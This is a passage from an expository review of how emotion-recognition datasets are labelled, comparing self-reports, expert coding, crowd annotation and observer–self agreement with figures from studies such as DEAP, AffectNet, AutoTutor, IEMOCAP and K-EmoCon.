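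According to *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009), women and men differ more in the emotion they report when they describe past, typical or imagined feelings than when they describe current ones. We would expect this if people filled gaps in memory with the belief that women are more emotional.

Robinson and Clore also measured how long people took to answer. When questions covered periods of up to a few weeks, people answered more slowly the longer the period was, as if they were searching through more memories. Beyond that, answers got no slower and sometimes got faster, as would be expected if people were consulting a ready-made belief. Robinson and Barrett then compared fast and slow answers in three studies with between 37 and 69 participants. When the question covered a long period, people's fast answers were more consistent with their general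 self-esteem than their slow answers were. The studies did not find this pattern for feelings "right now".

A larger study did not confirm the switch. Walentynowicz, Schneider and Stone (2018), in *The effects of time frames on self-report*, asked 469 adults about eight states, such as happiness, anger and pain, over periods from "now" to "last year". Response times kept rising as the periods got longer, and for six of the eight states a straight line described the increase best. People may therefore keep searching for particular memories even when the question covers months, rather than suddenly changing strategy after a few weeks. Beliefs could still influence the answers gradually more as the period gets longer.

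Recalled and momentary reports can differ considerably. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (2025) compares the two for rumination, the habit of dwelling on negative thoughts. Recalled rumination correlated at 0.28 to 0.47 with the average of people's momentary reports. Changes over time in the two measures correlated at only 0.03 to 0.20, possibly in part because change scores are unreliable. A dataset that labels a week of sensor data from one questionnaire at the end is much more exposed to this problem than DEAP.

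### The cost of asking during the experience

Asking people sooner relies less on memory but can disturb the experience. Rietveld (2020), in *The Effect of Temporal Supervision on the Prediction of Self-reported Emotion*, describes continuous self-report as intrusive because labelling their emotions makes people pay less attention to the stimulus. The burden depends on the task and the tool. In the study by Tianyi Zhang and colleagues, people watching videos on a phone did not report a higher mental workload when they used the touchscreen joystick, but this may not hold for games, which often keep both thumbs busy.

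Cang, Feng and MacLean (2021), in *What's In a Name*, let 20 people play a tense video game without interruption. The players then watched a recording of the game and their own faces, and described their feelings to an interviewer. They then watched it again and used a joystick to trace how stressed or relaxed they had been. The procedure took about two hours, and the researchers arranged the steps to reduce the strain on the players.

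A replay helps people remember what happened when, but it doesn't recreate the original situation. During the replay, the players already knew how each scene would end. They could also see their own expressions, so they may have judged their feelings partly as an outside observer would.

Asking about an emotion may also change it. Karim Kassam and Wendy Mendes (2013) gave people a difficult arithmetic task designed to make them angry or ashamed. Half of the participants reported their emotions during the experiment, and the others answered a control questionnaire. The two groups had different cardiovascular responses in the anger condition but not in the shame condition. This is a problem for datasets that include heart recordings, because the question can alter the classifier's input as well as the label.

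Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment suggests that live rating had little effect on which clips people found better or worse. Another group of students watched the same clips without giving live ratings and ranked them at the end. Their average rankings correlated with the first group's overall ratings at 0.81 for pleasant clips and 0.86 for unpleasant clips. But live rating could still have weakened everyone's feelings about all the clips equally, since that would not change the rankings.

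### Reliability with only one reporter

Inter-rater reliability requires at least two people to judge the same thing. DEAP has 32 ratings for each video, but each viewer rated a different thing, their own feeling. If one viewer gives a valence of 8 and another gives 3, both can be right. Agreement between viewers would show that the video affects people similarly, but would reveal little about how accurately each of them reported.

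Researchers can instead ask the same person twice. David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen (1988) gave students the PANAS, a questionnaire of 20 mood words, twice, eight weeks apart. When students described how they felt in general, the correlation between their two scores was 0.68 for positive mood and 0.71 for negative mood. When they described how they felt right now, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.45. People's moods change in eight weeks, so the lower values are not evidence that the students answered carelessly. This measure, called test-retest reliability, suits lasting traits better than brief emotions.

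A shorter gap leaves less time for change, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Students in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study rated every clip again at the end of the session, and these ratings correlated highly with the earlier ones. Players in Cang and colleagues' study labelled the same recording first in words and then by joystick, which made it harder to copy an answer. The two reports fell on the same side of the midpoint between relaxed and stressed 68.6% of the time, and their correlation was only 0.25. The change of format probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since the researchers had to convert the words into numbers, using positions each player had assigned to the words before the game.

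Researchers often compare groups of people rather than show one person the same stimulus twice, because a joke may be less funny the second time. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment, only some students knew in advance that they would rank the clips. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.85 for unpleasant clips but only 0.58 for pleasant ones. Students who hadn't been told ranked the puppy clip higher and the clip of waves on a beach lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman speculate that these students were judging the idea of a puppy more than the film they had seen. Such correlations compare averages over many people, which are steadier than the single rating that a classifier gets as its label.

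Finally, researchers can ask several questions about one feeling and check whether the answers are correlated. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha and rises with the number of questions and the correlations between them. For current mood on the PANAS, it was 0.89 for positive feelings and 0.85 for negative ones. Shorter scales can score much lower. *Misremembering Solitude* reports 0.68 for current pleasant, low-arousal feelings, such as calm, but 0.31 for unpleasant, low-arousal ones, such as loneliness and tiredness. The low figure doesn't necessarily mean that people reported their feelings badly, since a lonely person need not be tired. DEAP has only one valence rating per viewer and video, so researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha for those ratings.

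### Turning ratings into classes

Many classifiers predict "high" or "low" valence instead of a number, so researchers must choose a threshold for dividing the ratings. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same four clips from 1 to 9. They rank the clips in the same order, but Ana rates each one three points higher than Ben does. Ana's mean is 7, Ben's is 4, and their combined mean is 5.5.

| Clip | Ana's rating | Split at shared mean (5.5) | Split at Ana's mean (7) | Ben's rating | Split at shared mean (5.5) | Split at Ben's mean (4) |
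|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Low | Low | 2 | Low | Low |
| B | 6 | High | **Low** | 3 | Low | Low |
| C | 8 | High | High | 5 | Low | **High** |
| D | 9 | High | High | 6 | High | High |

With the shared threshold, Ana and Ben get different labels for clips B and C. Switching to personal thresholds changes two of the eight labels, so that Ana and Ben agree on every clip.

Personal thresholds are better if Ana uses higher numbers than Ben for the same feelings. But if she enjoyed all four clips more than he did, personal thresholds erase a real difference that the shared threshold preserves. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. Personal thresholds also make each label depend on the other clips. If Ana had watched several more clips that she rated 9, her mean could have risen above 8, and clip C would have become "low" even though she felt the same about it.

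Developers need several ratings from a person to calculate a personal mean, so they cannot use it to label a new user's first recording. If they include ratings from the test set in the mean, those ratings affect the training labels.

Koelstra and colleagues split DEAP's ratings into low and high at the middle of the scale for every participant. On average, 59% of a participant's videos counted as high in arousal, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between participants. For valence, the figures were 57% and 9 points. Some people therefore had many more "high" labels than others, and this imbalance can also affect a classifier's score.

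### The case for asking the person

The great advantage of self-report, as Scherer noted, is that only the person has direct access to the feeling. Rietveld points out that a self-report does not pass through anyone else's interpretation. Developers who want a classifier to recognise feelings need some evidence of what people felt, and at some point that evidence has to come from the people themselves.

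Critics can accept this and still doubt the reports, because access to a feeling does not guarantee an accurate description of it. Viewers may rate a funeral scene as unpleasant because they know that funerals are sad, even if they felt nothing. Researchers can reduce this confusion by asking explicitly about the viewer's feeling instead of the film. People's limited insight into their feelings is a reason to ask simpler questions sooner after the event, but it does not give an observer better access to those feelings.

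People may also hide emotions that embarrass them, such as shame, which is Rietveld's example. Privacy probably helps. DEAP's participants gave their ratings alone in the room, whereas Cang and colleagues' players first had to describe their feelings to an interviewer. Observer labels do not avoid the problem, because someone who conceals shame in a questionnaire may well hide it in their facial expression too.

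Careless answering is easier to detect. Walentynowicz and colleagues included three simple checks in their survey, such as picking the word closest in meaning to "happy" from a list of otherwise unrelated words. They excluded the 43 of 519 participants (8.3%) who failed at least one. Such checks miss people whose attention lapses only between them. Excluding participants is also harder in a small dataset. Removing the same share from DEAP would mean losing two or three of its 32 participants, along with all their EEG recordings.

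## How do experts and crowds annotate emotion, and does their agreement show that they are right?

A self-report label comes from only one person. Several observers can label the same recording, so researchers can measure how well they agree. Dataset papers often cite this agreement as evidence that the labels are good, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the observers had to judge and how they learned to judge it.

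### Coding muscles before emotions

Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered action units, most of which correspond to one muscle or a small group. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, unit 6 raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and unit 4 lowers the brows. A coder plays a recording repeatedly, often frame by frame, notes which units are active and when, and grades their intensity from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). Learning the system takes roughly 50 to 100 hours, and a minute of video can take more than an hour to code.

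Trainees qualify by coding a set of test clips, with a pass mark of 0.7. Their score is twice the number of units that both they and the expert coders recorded, divided by the trainee's total plus the experts' total. If a trainee records units 6 and 12 and the experts record 6, 12 and 25 (parted lips), the score is (2 × 2)/(2 + 3), or 0.8.

These codes describe only movement, so researchers apply a second set of rules to get an emotion label. Under these rules, for example, units 6 and 12 together mean happiness. A FACS-based label can go wrong at either step, but only mistakes in spotting movements show up as disagreement between coders. If the rules are wrong, every coder who applies them correctly gets the same wrong emotion.

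Michael Sayette and colleagues (2001) had pairs of certified coders score spontaneous facial expressions and found good to excellent agreement overall. This is strong evidence that coders can identify facial movements, which researchers can also check with electrodes over the muscles. Neither check tests the rules used to infer emotions from those movements.

### Observing pupils in a classroom

BROMP, the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol, is a method for labelling pupils' emotions live, usually while they use educational software. The observer watches pupils one at a time in an order fixed in advance, so a pupil who bangs on the desk gets no more attention than a quiet one. The observer watches each pupil for up to 20 seconds, preferably with side glances so the pupil doesn't notice, then records the first emotional state they can identify and moves on. The usual options are boredom,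 confusion, frustration, delight and engaged concentration, with a separate code for cases the observer cannot classify. An app on the observer's phone timestamps each label, so researchers can match it to the software's record of what the pupil was doing.

An observer who spends 20 seconds on each of 25 pupils takes a little over eight minutes to complete a round. Each pupil gets about six labels in a 50-minute lesson, and the observer misses whatever that pupil does between them.

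A BROMP observer makes one overall judgement from the pupil's face, posture, speech and situation, without listing muscle movements first. To qualify, trainees must code the same pupils at the same moments as a certified observer and reach a kappa of at least 0.6. Certification shows that a trainee uses the categories as the certified observer does. It does not show whether the pupils would use them the same way. According to *Says Who?*, classifiers trained on BROMP labels capture something different from those trained on self-reports.

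### Crowd workers and the green screen

A crowd worker typically reads a page of instructions and labels clips at home for a small payment per clip. Researchers compensate for the lack of training by screening workers and assigning several to each clip. Alec Burmania and colleagues (2016) developed a check that mixes in clips other people have already rated and stops workers whose answers stray too far from the earlier ratings. It catches careless workers, but it can also exclude attentive ones who hear emotion differently from the majority.

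In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) first tested annotators on tasks with objective answers, since emotion has none to score them against. Using PAGAN, a web platform for labelling video continuously, annotators turned a mouse wheel to follow the changing brightness of a green screen for a minute, then the pitch of a tone. They then watched 30 one-minute videos of shooting games and tracked how engaged the player seemed.

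Ten of the annotators were research staff or master's students at the University of Malta. The other ten were crowd workers, chosen from 25 for doing best on the brightness and pitch tests. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha for the crowd workers was only 0.16 for brightness and −0.13 for pitch, compared with 0.62 and 0.73 for the trained Malta group. For engagement, Barthet and colleagues compared each annotator with the median of the others in their group, using a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how often two traces move in the same direction. The trained annotators averaged 0.30 and the crowd workers −0.26.

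This gap may have more to do with working conditions than with training. The trained annotators all used the same equipment in the same room, with a researcher present, whereas the crowd workers used their own equipment wherever they liked. Noticing that a screen is getting brighter takes no knowledge of emotion, so the crowd's poor results on that task suggest inattention or technical problems.

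The brightness and pitch tests correctly predicted whether an annotator would be reliable on engagement for 16 of the 20 people. But group membership alone would have predicted 19 correctly, because all ten crowd workers were unreliable on engagement and nine of the ten trained annotators were reliable. Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. For the crowd workers, Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 and 0.97 on the two tests, while Cohen's kappa was 0.00 on both.

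### Agreement on faces, conversations and voices

AffectNet contains about 420,000 face images, most labelled by a single annotator. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, asked 13 people to relabel 800 of these images. They chose 100 images from each of eight categories that a trained annotator had found confusing.

In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) took 200 utterances from each of four conversation benchmarks. Four people each chose one emotion for every utterance, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth vote. Two of the benchmarks, MELD and EmoryNLP, come from the sitcom *Friends*. DailyDialog contains everyday two-person conversations, and IEMOCAP contains the actors' dialogues described earlier.

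For *EMOVOME*, Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues (2024) collected 999 voice messages that 100 Spanish speakers had already sent to people they knew. Three non-experts rated every message, and two clinical psychologists each rated half.

| Material | What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, confusing images | Emotion category | Mean correlation | 0.55 |
| AffectNet, confusing images | Valence | Mean correlation | 0.87 |
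| AffectNet, confusing images | Arousal | Mean correlation | 0.47 |
| MELD | Emotion category | Mean kappa | 0.43 |
| DailyDialog | Emotion category | Mean kappa | 0.29 |
| IEMOCAP | Emotion category | Mean kappa | 0.27 |
| EmoryNLP | Emotion category | Mean kappa | 0.14 |
| EMOVOME | Valence (3 levels) | Kappa, range over pairs | 0.61–0.75 |
| EMOVOME | Arousal (3 levels) | Kappa, range over pairs | 0.08–0.41 |

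Raters agreed more about valence than about arousal for both the faces and the voice messages, although correlations and kappas are not directly comparable. The words of a message probably help raters judge valence, since a listener can tell that someone is passing on bad news whatever their tone.

On AffectNet, 8,658 of the 10,400 new votes (83%) differed from the original labels, compared with the 87.5% expected from random voting among eight categories. The new raters chose "neutral" and "happy" much more often, and many faces originally labelled "contempt" moved into those categories. These figures apply only to images selected for being confusing. In a test by AffectNet's developers, two annotators agreed on about 61% of 36,000 images. It's unclear which labels are better for the confusing images, since nobody knows what the people in them felt.

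The gap between MELD and EmoryNLP is striking because both use the same sitcom. It could arise because EmoryNLP's categories include "peaceful" and "powerful", which are hard to recognise in a line of dialogue, or because MELD's annotators had more than the text to work with. Across the four benchmarks, strong agreement occurred in only 35% of cases, mostly on neutral utterances. A benchmark that kept only those cases would lose many of its examples of fear and disgust.

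Agreement also depends on how much of the situation raters see. In *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard studied videos of people using tutoring software. Raters agreed well after watching a person's full 30-minute video, but agreement fell below chance when they labelled eight-second clips. The longer video lets raters learn a person's usual expression and see what they are reacting to. It also gives all the raters the same story about the session, which could raise agreement even if that story is wrong.

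Professional expertise did not clearly help in EMOVOME. The psychologists' valence ratings agreed less with the non-experts' (kappas of 0.61 to 0.65) than the non-experts' did with each other (0.70 to 0.75). Because the two psychologists never rated the same message, Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues could not measure whether experts agree more with each other. Classifiers also predicted the non-experts' labels better than the psychologists', with a UAR of 61.4% compared with 57.5% for valence, and 58.7% compared with 43.6% for arousal. But each message had three non-expert ratings and only one from a psychologist, so this is not a fair test of expertise.

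Experts did agree more than non-experts in a related task, recognising techniques of social influence in text. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 among experts and 0.29 among non-experts at the start of the project. By the end, alpha had risen slightly to 0.41 among experts and had barely changed among non-experts.

### Carelessness, boundaries and ambiguity

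A kappa of 0.3 can result from careless raters, from raters who define "annoyance" differently, or from sentences that support two readings. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by looking at what each rater did.

In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, most about a sentence long, with up to three of eight emotions each. One assistant labelled only 184 passages and left most of the others blank, although "no emotion" was an option. Ohman and Koufakou measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 if two people assign an emotion to exactly the same passages and 0 if they never assign it to the same one. With blanks counted as "no emotion", this assistant's average score with each of the other two was about 0.08. On the 184 labelled passages,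 it was 0.38 with one assistant and 0.39 with the other.

Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from missing data. But Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, note that the other two assistants also agreed more with each other on those 184 passages (0.49, up from 0.38). The passages were probably easier, which would account for part of the improvement.

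Another way to check for carelessness is to ask the same person twice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, compared with 0.32 to 0.33 between annotators. Much of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individuals labelling inconsistently. However, some of the changed labels could be improvements, because the annotators had gained experience in between.

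Even careful raters can draw the boundaries between emotions in different places. Porayska-Pomsta, Mavrikis and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Elicitation Methods for Affect Modelling in Education* that a label's meaning depends partly on the context and vocabulary of the person who assigns it. Öhman and colleagues looked for such differences in GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments with 27 emotion categories and 82 raters, by comparing each rater with others who had judged the same comments. Most raters chose about as many labels as the others, but one assigned almost two more per comment on average. Even after allowing for each rater's tendency to assign more or fewer labels, some often combined one pair of neighbouring emotions while keeping another pair apart. Clearer definitions could reduce this disagreement, but someone would still have to decide where the boundary belongs.

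Other disagreements seem to come from the text itself. The two assistants who labelled most of the Hemingway passages chose the same first emotion for only 42%, but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Random mistakes would not concentrate on particular pairs of emotions.

When one assistant chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, yet each assistant chose both for the same passage less often than expected by chance. The assistants apparently treated the two emotions as alternative readings of a passage, not as a mixture. Some passages support several reasonable answers. For the passage in which the old fisherman eats raw fish to keep up his strength, one assistant chose disgust, anger and anticipation, while the other chose anger and anticipation and wrote in "determination", which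 was not on the list.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues tried to predict rater agreement from features such as whether the speaker's intention was clear and whether the utterance contained an emotion word. Their simple classifier correctly identified agreement as low, medium or high 84% of the time on MELD and 58% on EmoryNLP. This suggests that disagreement is not just random error, but they labelled only 100 utterances per benchmark for these features and tested on a quarter of them.

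Raters may also disagree about whether an emotion is present but agree about how strong it is once they recognise it. Öhman and colleagues found this in BRIGHTER, in which raters score several emotions in each text from 0 to 3. Raters disagreed about twice as much over whether fear or anxiety was present as over whether anger was (0.46 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). Among raters who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength varied little between emotions.

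Soft labels keep the vote shares but cannot distinguish all these cases. If two of three raters choose "fear" and the third chooses "anticipation", the shares are two thirds and one third. The shares are the same if one rater chooses both emotions, another chooses only fear and the third chooses no emotion. Anticipation is a competing reading in the first case and an additional emotion in the second, so researchers need each rater's answers to tell the two cases apart.

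### What discussion improves

Many projects try to reduce disagreement by having annotators label a small batch, discuss their differences, revise the codebook and repeat. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators did this while learning to identify psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations. Their kappa rose from 0.43 in the second round to 0.67 in the fourth. It was still 0.64 when they labelled the full dataset independently, so they could apply what they had learned without further discussion. However, both annotators saw suggestions from the same software, which could have made their answers more alike.

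D'Mello (2016), in *On the Influence of an Iterative Affect Annotation Approach*, tested whether discussion also brings observers closer to the person's own report. In each of nine rounds, pairs of observers labelled and discussed new video of people who had already labelled their own emotions. Agreement between observers was 64% higher in the last round than in the first, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Their agreement with the people's own labels did not improve noticeably and stayed well below their agreement with each other.

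The observers had learned to apply the labels in the same way, but this did not help them identify what the people said they felt. Self-reports contain errors too, so even perfect observers would not match them completely, but if discussion had taught observers to recognise feelings better, agreement with self-report should still have risen somewhat. A researcher who looked only at agreement between observers would have concluded that the labels were becoming much more accurate.

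### Agreement on the wrong answer

The chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* describes a reliable process as necessary but not sufficient for correct annotations. It also requires annotators to work independently, because two people who confer can agree without either having good evidence. But shared training or culture can still influence annotators who label independently. The listeners in Scherer's jury study, for example, shared a mistaken idea of how emotionally stable people sound.

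Annotators can also agree on something other than what the person felt. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, outside annotators agreed well on "desire" in customer-service messages, with a kappa above 0.64, but some participants reported feeling neutral when annotators saw desire. A customer who asks for a refund clearly wants something, and annotators can easily agree on that even if the customer feels no particular emotion.

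A codebook can produce the same problem even when everyone follows it perfectly. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 moments, and the person shown is angry in 50 of them. People scowl in 30% of the angry moments and in 10% of the others, when they are concentrating or facing the sun. That makes 15 angry scowls and 95 scowls without anger. If the codebook defines a scowl as anger, two perfect coders will label all 110 moments "anger" and reach a kappa of 1. That label will be correct for only 15 of the 110 moments (14%), and the coders will miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

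Pressure for high agreement can make such problems worse. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), which concerns annotation in education, warns that high inter-rater reliability can hide shallow labels and early consensus that excludes other valid interpretations. Annotators agree much more easily on whether someone is smiling than on whether the person is pleased, so a project can raise its agreement by asking about smiles instead.

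### From expressions to feelings

The scowl example depends on how often people scowl when they are angry and when they are not. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They argue that researchers can infer an emotion from a facial movement only if the movement occurs regularly with that emotion and rarely without it. The relationship should also hold across situations and cultures, and researchers need independent evidence that the person had the emotion.

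According to a review by Barrett and colleagues, angry adults in urban societies scowl in less than 30% of cases on average, though this is more often than chance. People also scowl for other reasons. The researchers concluded that software may detect a scowl accurately but cannot infer anger from the scowl alone.

A later meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2021) also found a loose connection between emotions and expressions. When people experienced one of the six emotions, they showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time, or 23% when the researchers included partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the expression was about 0.3. Rainer Reisenzein and colleagues (2013) found a close connection between amusement and smiling in several experiments, but weaker connections between most other emotions and their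 expressions. They argued that neither weak emotions nor suppressed expressions could explain the mismatches.

Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy (2023), who defend expression coding, replied that the same meta-analysis shows a reliable association between emotions and the predicted expressions. A correlation of 0.3 is respectable in psychology. Other defenders argue that the tests are too strict because they require a complete textbook expression and ignore the voice, posture and the many expressions outside the classic six.

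The timing of self-reports can also hide their connection to expressions. Erika Rosenberg and Paul Ekman (1994) had people report their emotions for particular moments of a film, and most participants' reports matched their expressions in category. A single rating for the whole film would have combined moments with and without an expression.

Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression occurred in similar contexts around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not random. But the software was trained on observers' labels, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so the study does not show how accurately those labels identify feelings.

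The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what to conclude from them. A correlation of 0.3 is enough to show that expressions contain information about feelings. But it also means that one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is far too little to treat the expression in a single clip as a record of the feeling. Perfect agreement among FACS coders would not change this, because the weak correlation is between feelings and facial movements, and the coders record only the movements.

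### When the target is what observers perceive

The problem largely disappears if researchers want to know how an emotion comes across. A company developing a synthetic voice may want it to sound cheerful, and the software has no feeling to report. A manager may want to know whether customers hear an employee as impatient, whatever the employee feels. In such cases listeners' judgements are direct evidence of what the label should record, including any stereotype the listeners share. If nearly everyone hears a low voice as calm, "calm" is the correct label for how it comes across.

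Agreement among raters then comes close to validity, provided that the raters resemble the people whose perceptions matter and have the same information as those people. Kim and Wallraven's 13 raters all came from Korea University, so their agreement does not establish how people elsewhere would see the same faces. Raters who watch a full half-hour video may agree on an emotion that a passer-by would not notice.

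Expert training can even be a disadvantage when the label is meant to record what most people perceive. A FACS coder may notice a slight facial movement that ordinary viewers miss, and a clinician may hear anxiety in a voice that sounds calm to most people. The clinician might be right about how the speaker feels, but "anxious" would still be the wrong label for this purpose.

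## How far do people's own reports and observers' labels agree?

If a label is meant to record what a person felt, researchers need to know how closely observers' labels match that person's own report. They can measure this only on recordings that both the person and observers have labelled. Observers usually agree with one another more than with the person they are watching, but the gap varies, and part of it comes from how researchers collected and compared the labels.

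### Learners, peers and trained judges

In *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor* (Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues, 2006), 28 students at the University of Memphis spent 32 minutes with AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. It asks a difficult question about computers, then gives hints and feedback as the student types short answers. Straight afterwards, the students watched a video of their own face alongside a recording of the screen. The video stopped every 20 seconds, and they marked whether they had felt boredom, confusion, flow (absorbed interest), frustration, delight, surprise or nothing in particular. They could also pause it whenever they noticed an emotion between stops.

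A week later, each student came back and labelled another student's session on the same topic. Two research assistants independently labelled all 28 sessions. They had trained extensively in the Facial Action Coding System and in how tutoring conversations work. With four people labelling each session, Graesser and colleagues could calculate Cohen's kappa for six pairs.

| Pair | All judgements | 20-second stops | Voluntary pauses |
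|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Learner and judge 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Peer and judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Peer and judge 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Judge 1 and judge 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The judges' labels agreed with the learners' own reports better than the peers' labels did, and Graesser and colleagues concluded that training makes observers more accurate as well as more consistent. But the judges also had far more practice, since each judge labelled 28 sessions and each peer labelled only one. The researchers could not tell whether knowledge of faces or knowledge of tutoring had helped.

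The trained judges agreed with the untrained peers about as well as with the learners, and at the voluntary pauses they agreed more with the peers. A judge's label therefore predicted another observer's label at least as well as it predicted the learner's own report.

Agreement was much higher at the voluntary pauses because more emotion was visible. At the 20-second stops, 37% of the labels were "neutral" and another 36% were flow or boredom, which may barely show. At the voluntary pauses, 76% were confusion, delight or frustration. But each pair of judges had only 78 to 180 judgements at these pauses, compared with about 2,500 at the regular stops. The number probably varied because both judges had to have marked the same moment. If so, the 0.71 excludes every emotion that only one judge noticed, and it is a poor measure of agreement over a whole session.

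Graesser and colleagues thought that when learners and experts disagreed, learners might be the better source for some emotions and experts for others, and suggested combining the two.

### Actors rating their own scenes

Six IEMOCAP actors rated their own improvised scenes, using the same categories and scales as the listeners. In an earlier comparison, the actors chose the listeners' majority label for 60% of the turns, while individual listeners chose it for 79%. That comparison favoured the listeners because their own votes had helped decide the majority.

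Busso and Narayanan therefore calculated Fleiss' kappa with and without each rater. Adding an actor's labels lowered kappa by 0.022 on average, whereas adding another listener's raised it by 0.009. Kappa fell for all six actors, but the difference between actors and listeners is small compared with the variation among listeners. One listener, who had labelled 2,352 turns, lowered kappa by 0.028, a larger drop than four of the six actors caused. The actors also agreed less on a second measure, based on how widely the votes spread across categories, and this difference was statistically significant.

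Some of the disagreement may be about vocabulary. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the listeners, and then typed words such as "irritation", "curious" and "shocked". An actor who writes "irritation" where the listeners chose "anger" may be describing nearly the same emotion.

Busso and Narayanan found no significant difference between actors and listeners on the scales for valence, arousal and dominance. They compared each rater's scores with the average of the other two people who rated the same turn. The average distance was 1.30 for the actors and 1.34 for the listeners (p = 0.115), and the correlations for valence were 0.80 and 0.79.

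This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Only two listeners and the actor rated each turn, so the average each listener was compared with always included the actor's rating, which makes a gap between listeners and actors harder to see. Busso and Narayanan had also rescaled the ratings to a common mean and spread, which removes any constant difference in level. Before rescaling, actors gave the lowest or highest valence rating to 20.4% of turns, and listeners to 12.5%. The two groups largely agreed on which turns were more pleasant, but they used the scale differently.

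The actors were also rating their own performances, and Busso and Narayanan assumed that these ratings would be close to the intended emotion. As with other acted speech, the results do not show how well listeners recognise feelings.

### Debaters, partners and outsiders

In *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) collected emotion labels from each speaker, the speaker's partner and outside observers. They randomly paired 32 students at a Korean university for debates of about ten minutes, in English, on whether South Korea should accept Yemeni refugees on Jeju Island. After a break, the students watched footage of themselves and of their partner and rated the emotions in every five-second stretch. The experimenters told them to rate their own footage by what they had felt, not what they saw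 on their faces. Five outside observers then rated the same footage.

Most ratings were close to neutral, and Krippendorff's alpha was generally low, even though Park and colleagues had adjusted the ratings in a way that favours agreement, by subtracting each rater's most common score for that debater. Suppose a debater rates her own cheerfulness 1 for most of the debate and 2 near the end, while her partner gives her 3 and then 4. After the subtraction, the two sets match perfectly. As with personal thresholds for self-reports, the subtraction also hides any real difference, such as the partner's tendency to see her as more cheerful than she felt.

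For arousal, 22 of the 32 debaters agreed more with the outsiders than with their partner, and across all 32, agreement with the outsiders was higher by 0.145 on average. This may be because Park and colleagues combined the five outsiders' labels by majority vote, which cancels out some individual errors, whereas each debater had only one partner. That explanation is simpler than concluding that partners are poor observers, perhaps because they were busy arguing. Park and colleagues warned that people may restrain their emotions in a debate, so agreement could be higher in ordinary conversation.

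### Customers who said thank you

For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, 179 people acted out customer-service problems in written chats with what they believed was a chatbot. A student typed the replies and tried to steer each chat towards a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant ending. The participants labelled their own messages from one chat, and three annotators labelled the same 838 messages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the annotators, but averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the participant.

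The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other about gratitude, for example, with a kappa of 0.96, probably because customers express it in set phrases such as "thank you". But of the messages that either the annotators or the participants labelled as gratitude, only 28% got that label from both. People also thank service agents out of politeness, and the annotators could not distinguish this from felt gratitude.

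The same measure shows which emotions participants and annotators labelled differently. Messages that participants labelled "relief" overlapped by 17.4% with those that annotators labelled "gratitude", and by 6.2% with those they labelled "joy". For example, a customer whose flight is rebooked may feel mainly relief but type "thanks so much!" Participants' "neutral" overlapped with annotators' "desire" by 15.0%. Participants' "annoyance" overlapped with annotators' "neutral" by 11.7%, so annotators missed some annoyance that participants had kept out of their wording.

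The participants' own labels also contribute to the gap. Participants labelled only their first chat, and did so after finishing all twelve, which took about an hour and a half. They had no training in the categories, whereas two of the annotators were trained and the third was the lead researcher. Since the problems were invented, some participants may also have reported how a customer would feel rather than how they felt themselves.

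### Random error and shared bias

Two people can disagree because each makes random mistakes, or because one consistently sees something the other does not. A rough calculation with the customer-service figures suggests that random mistakes do not explain all of the disagreement.

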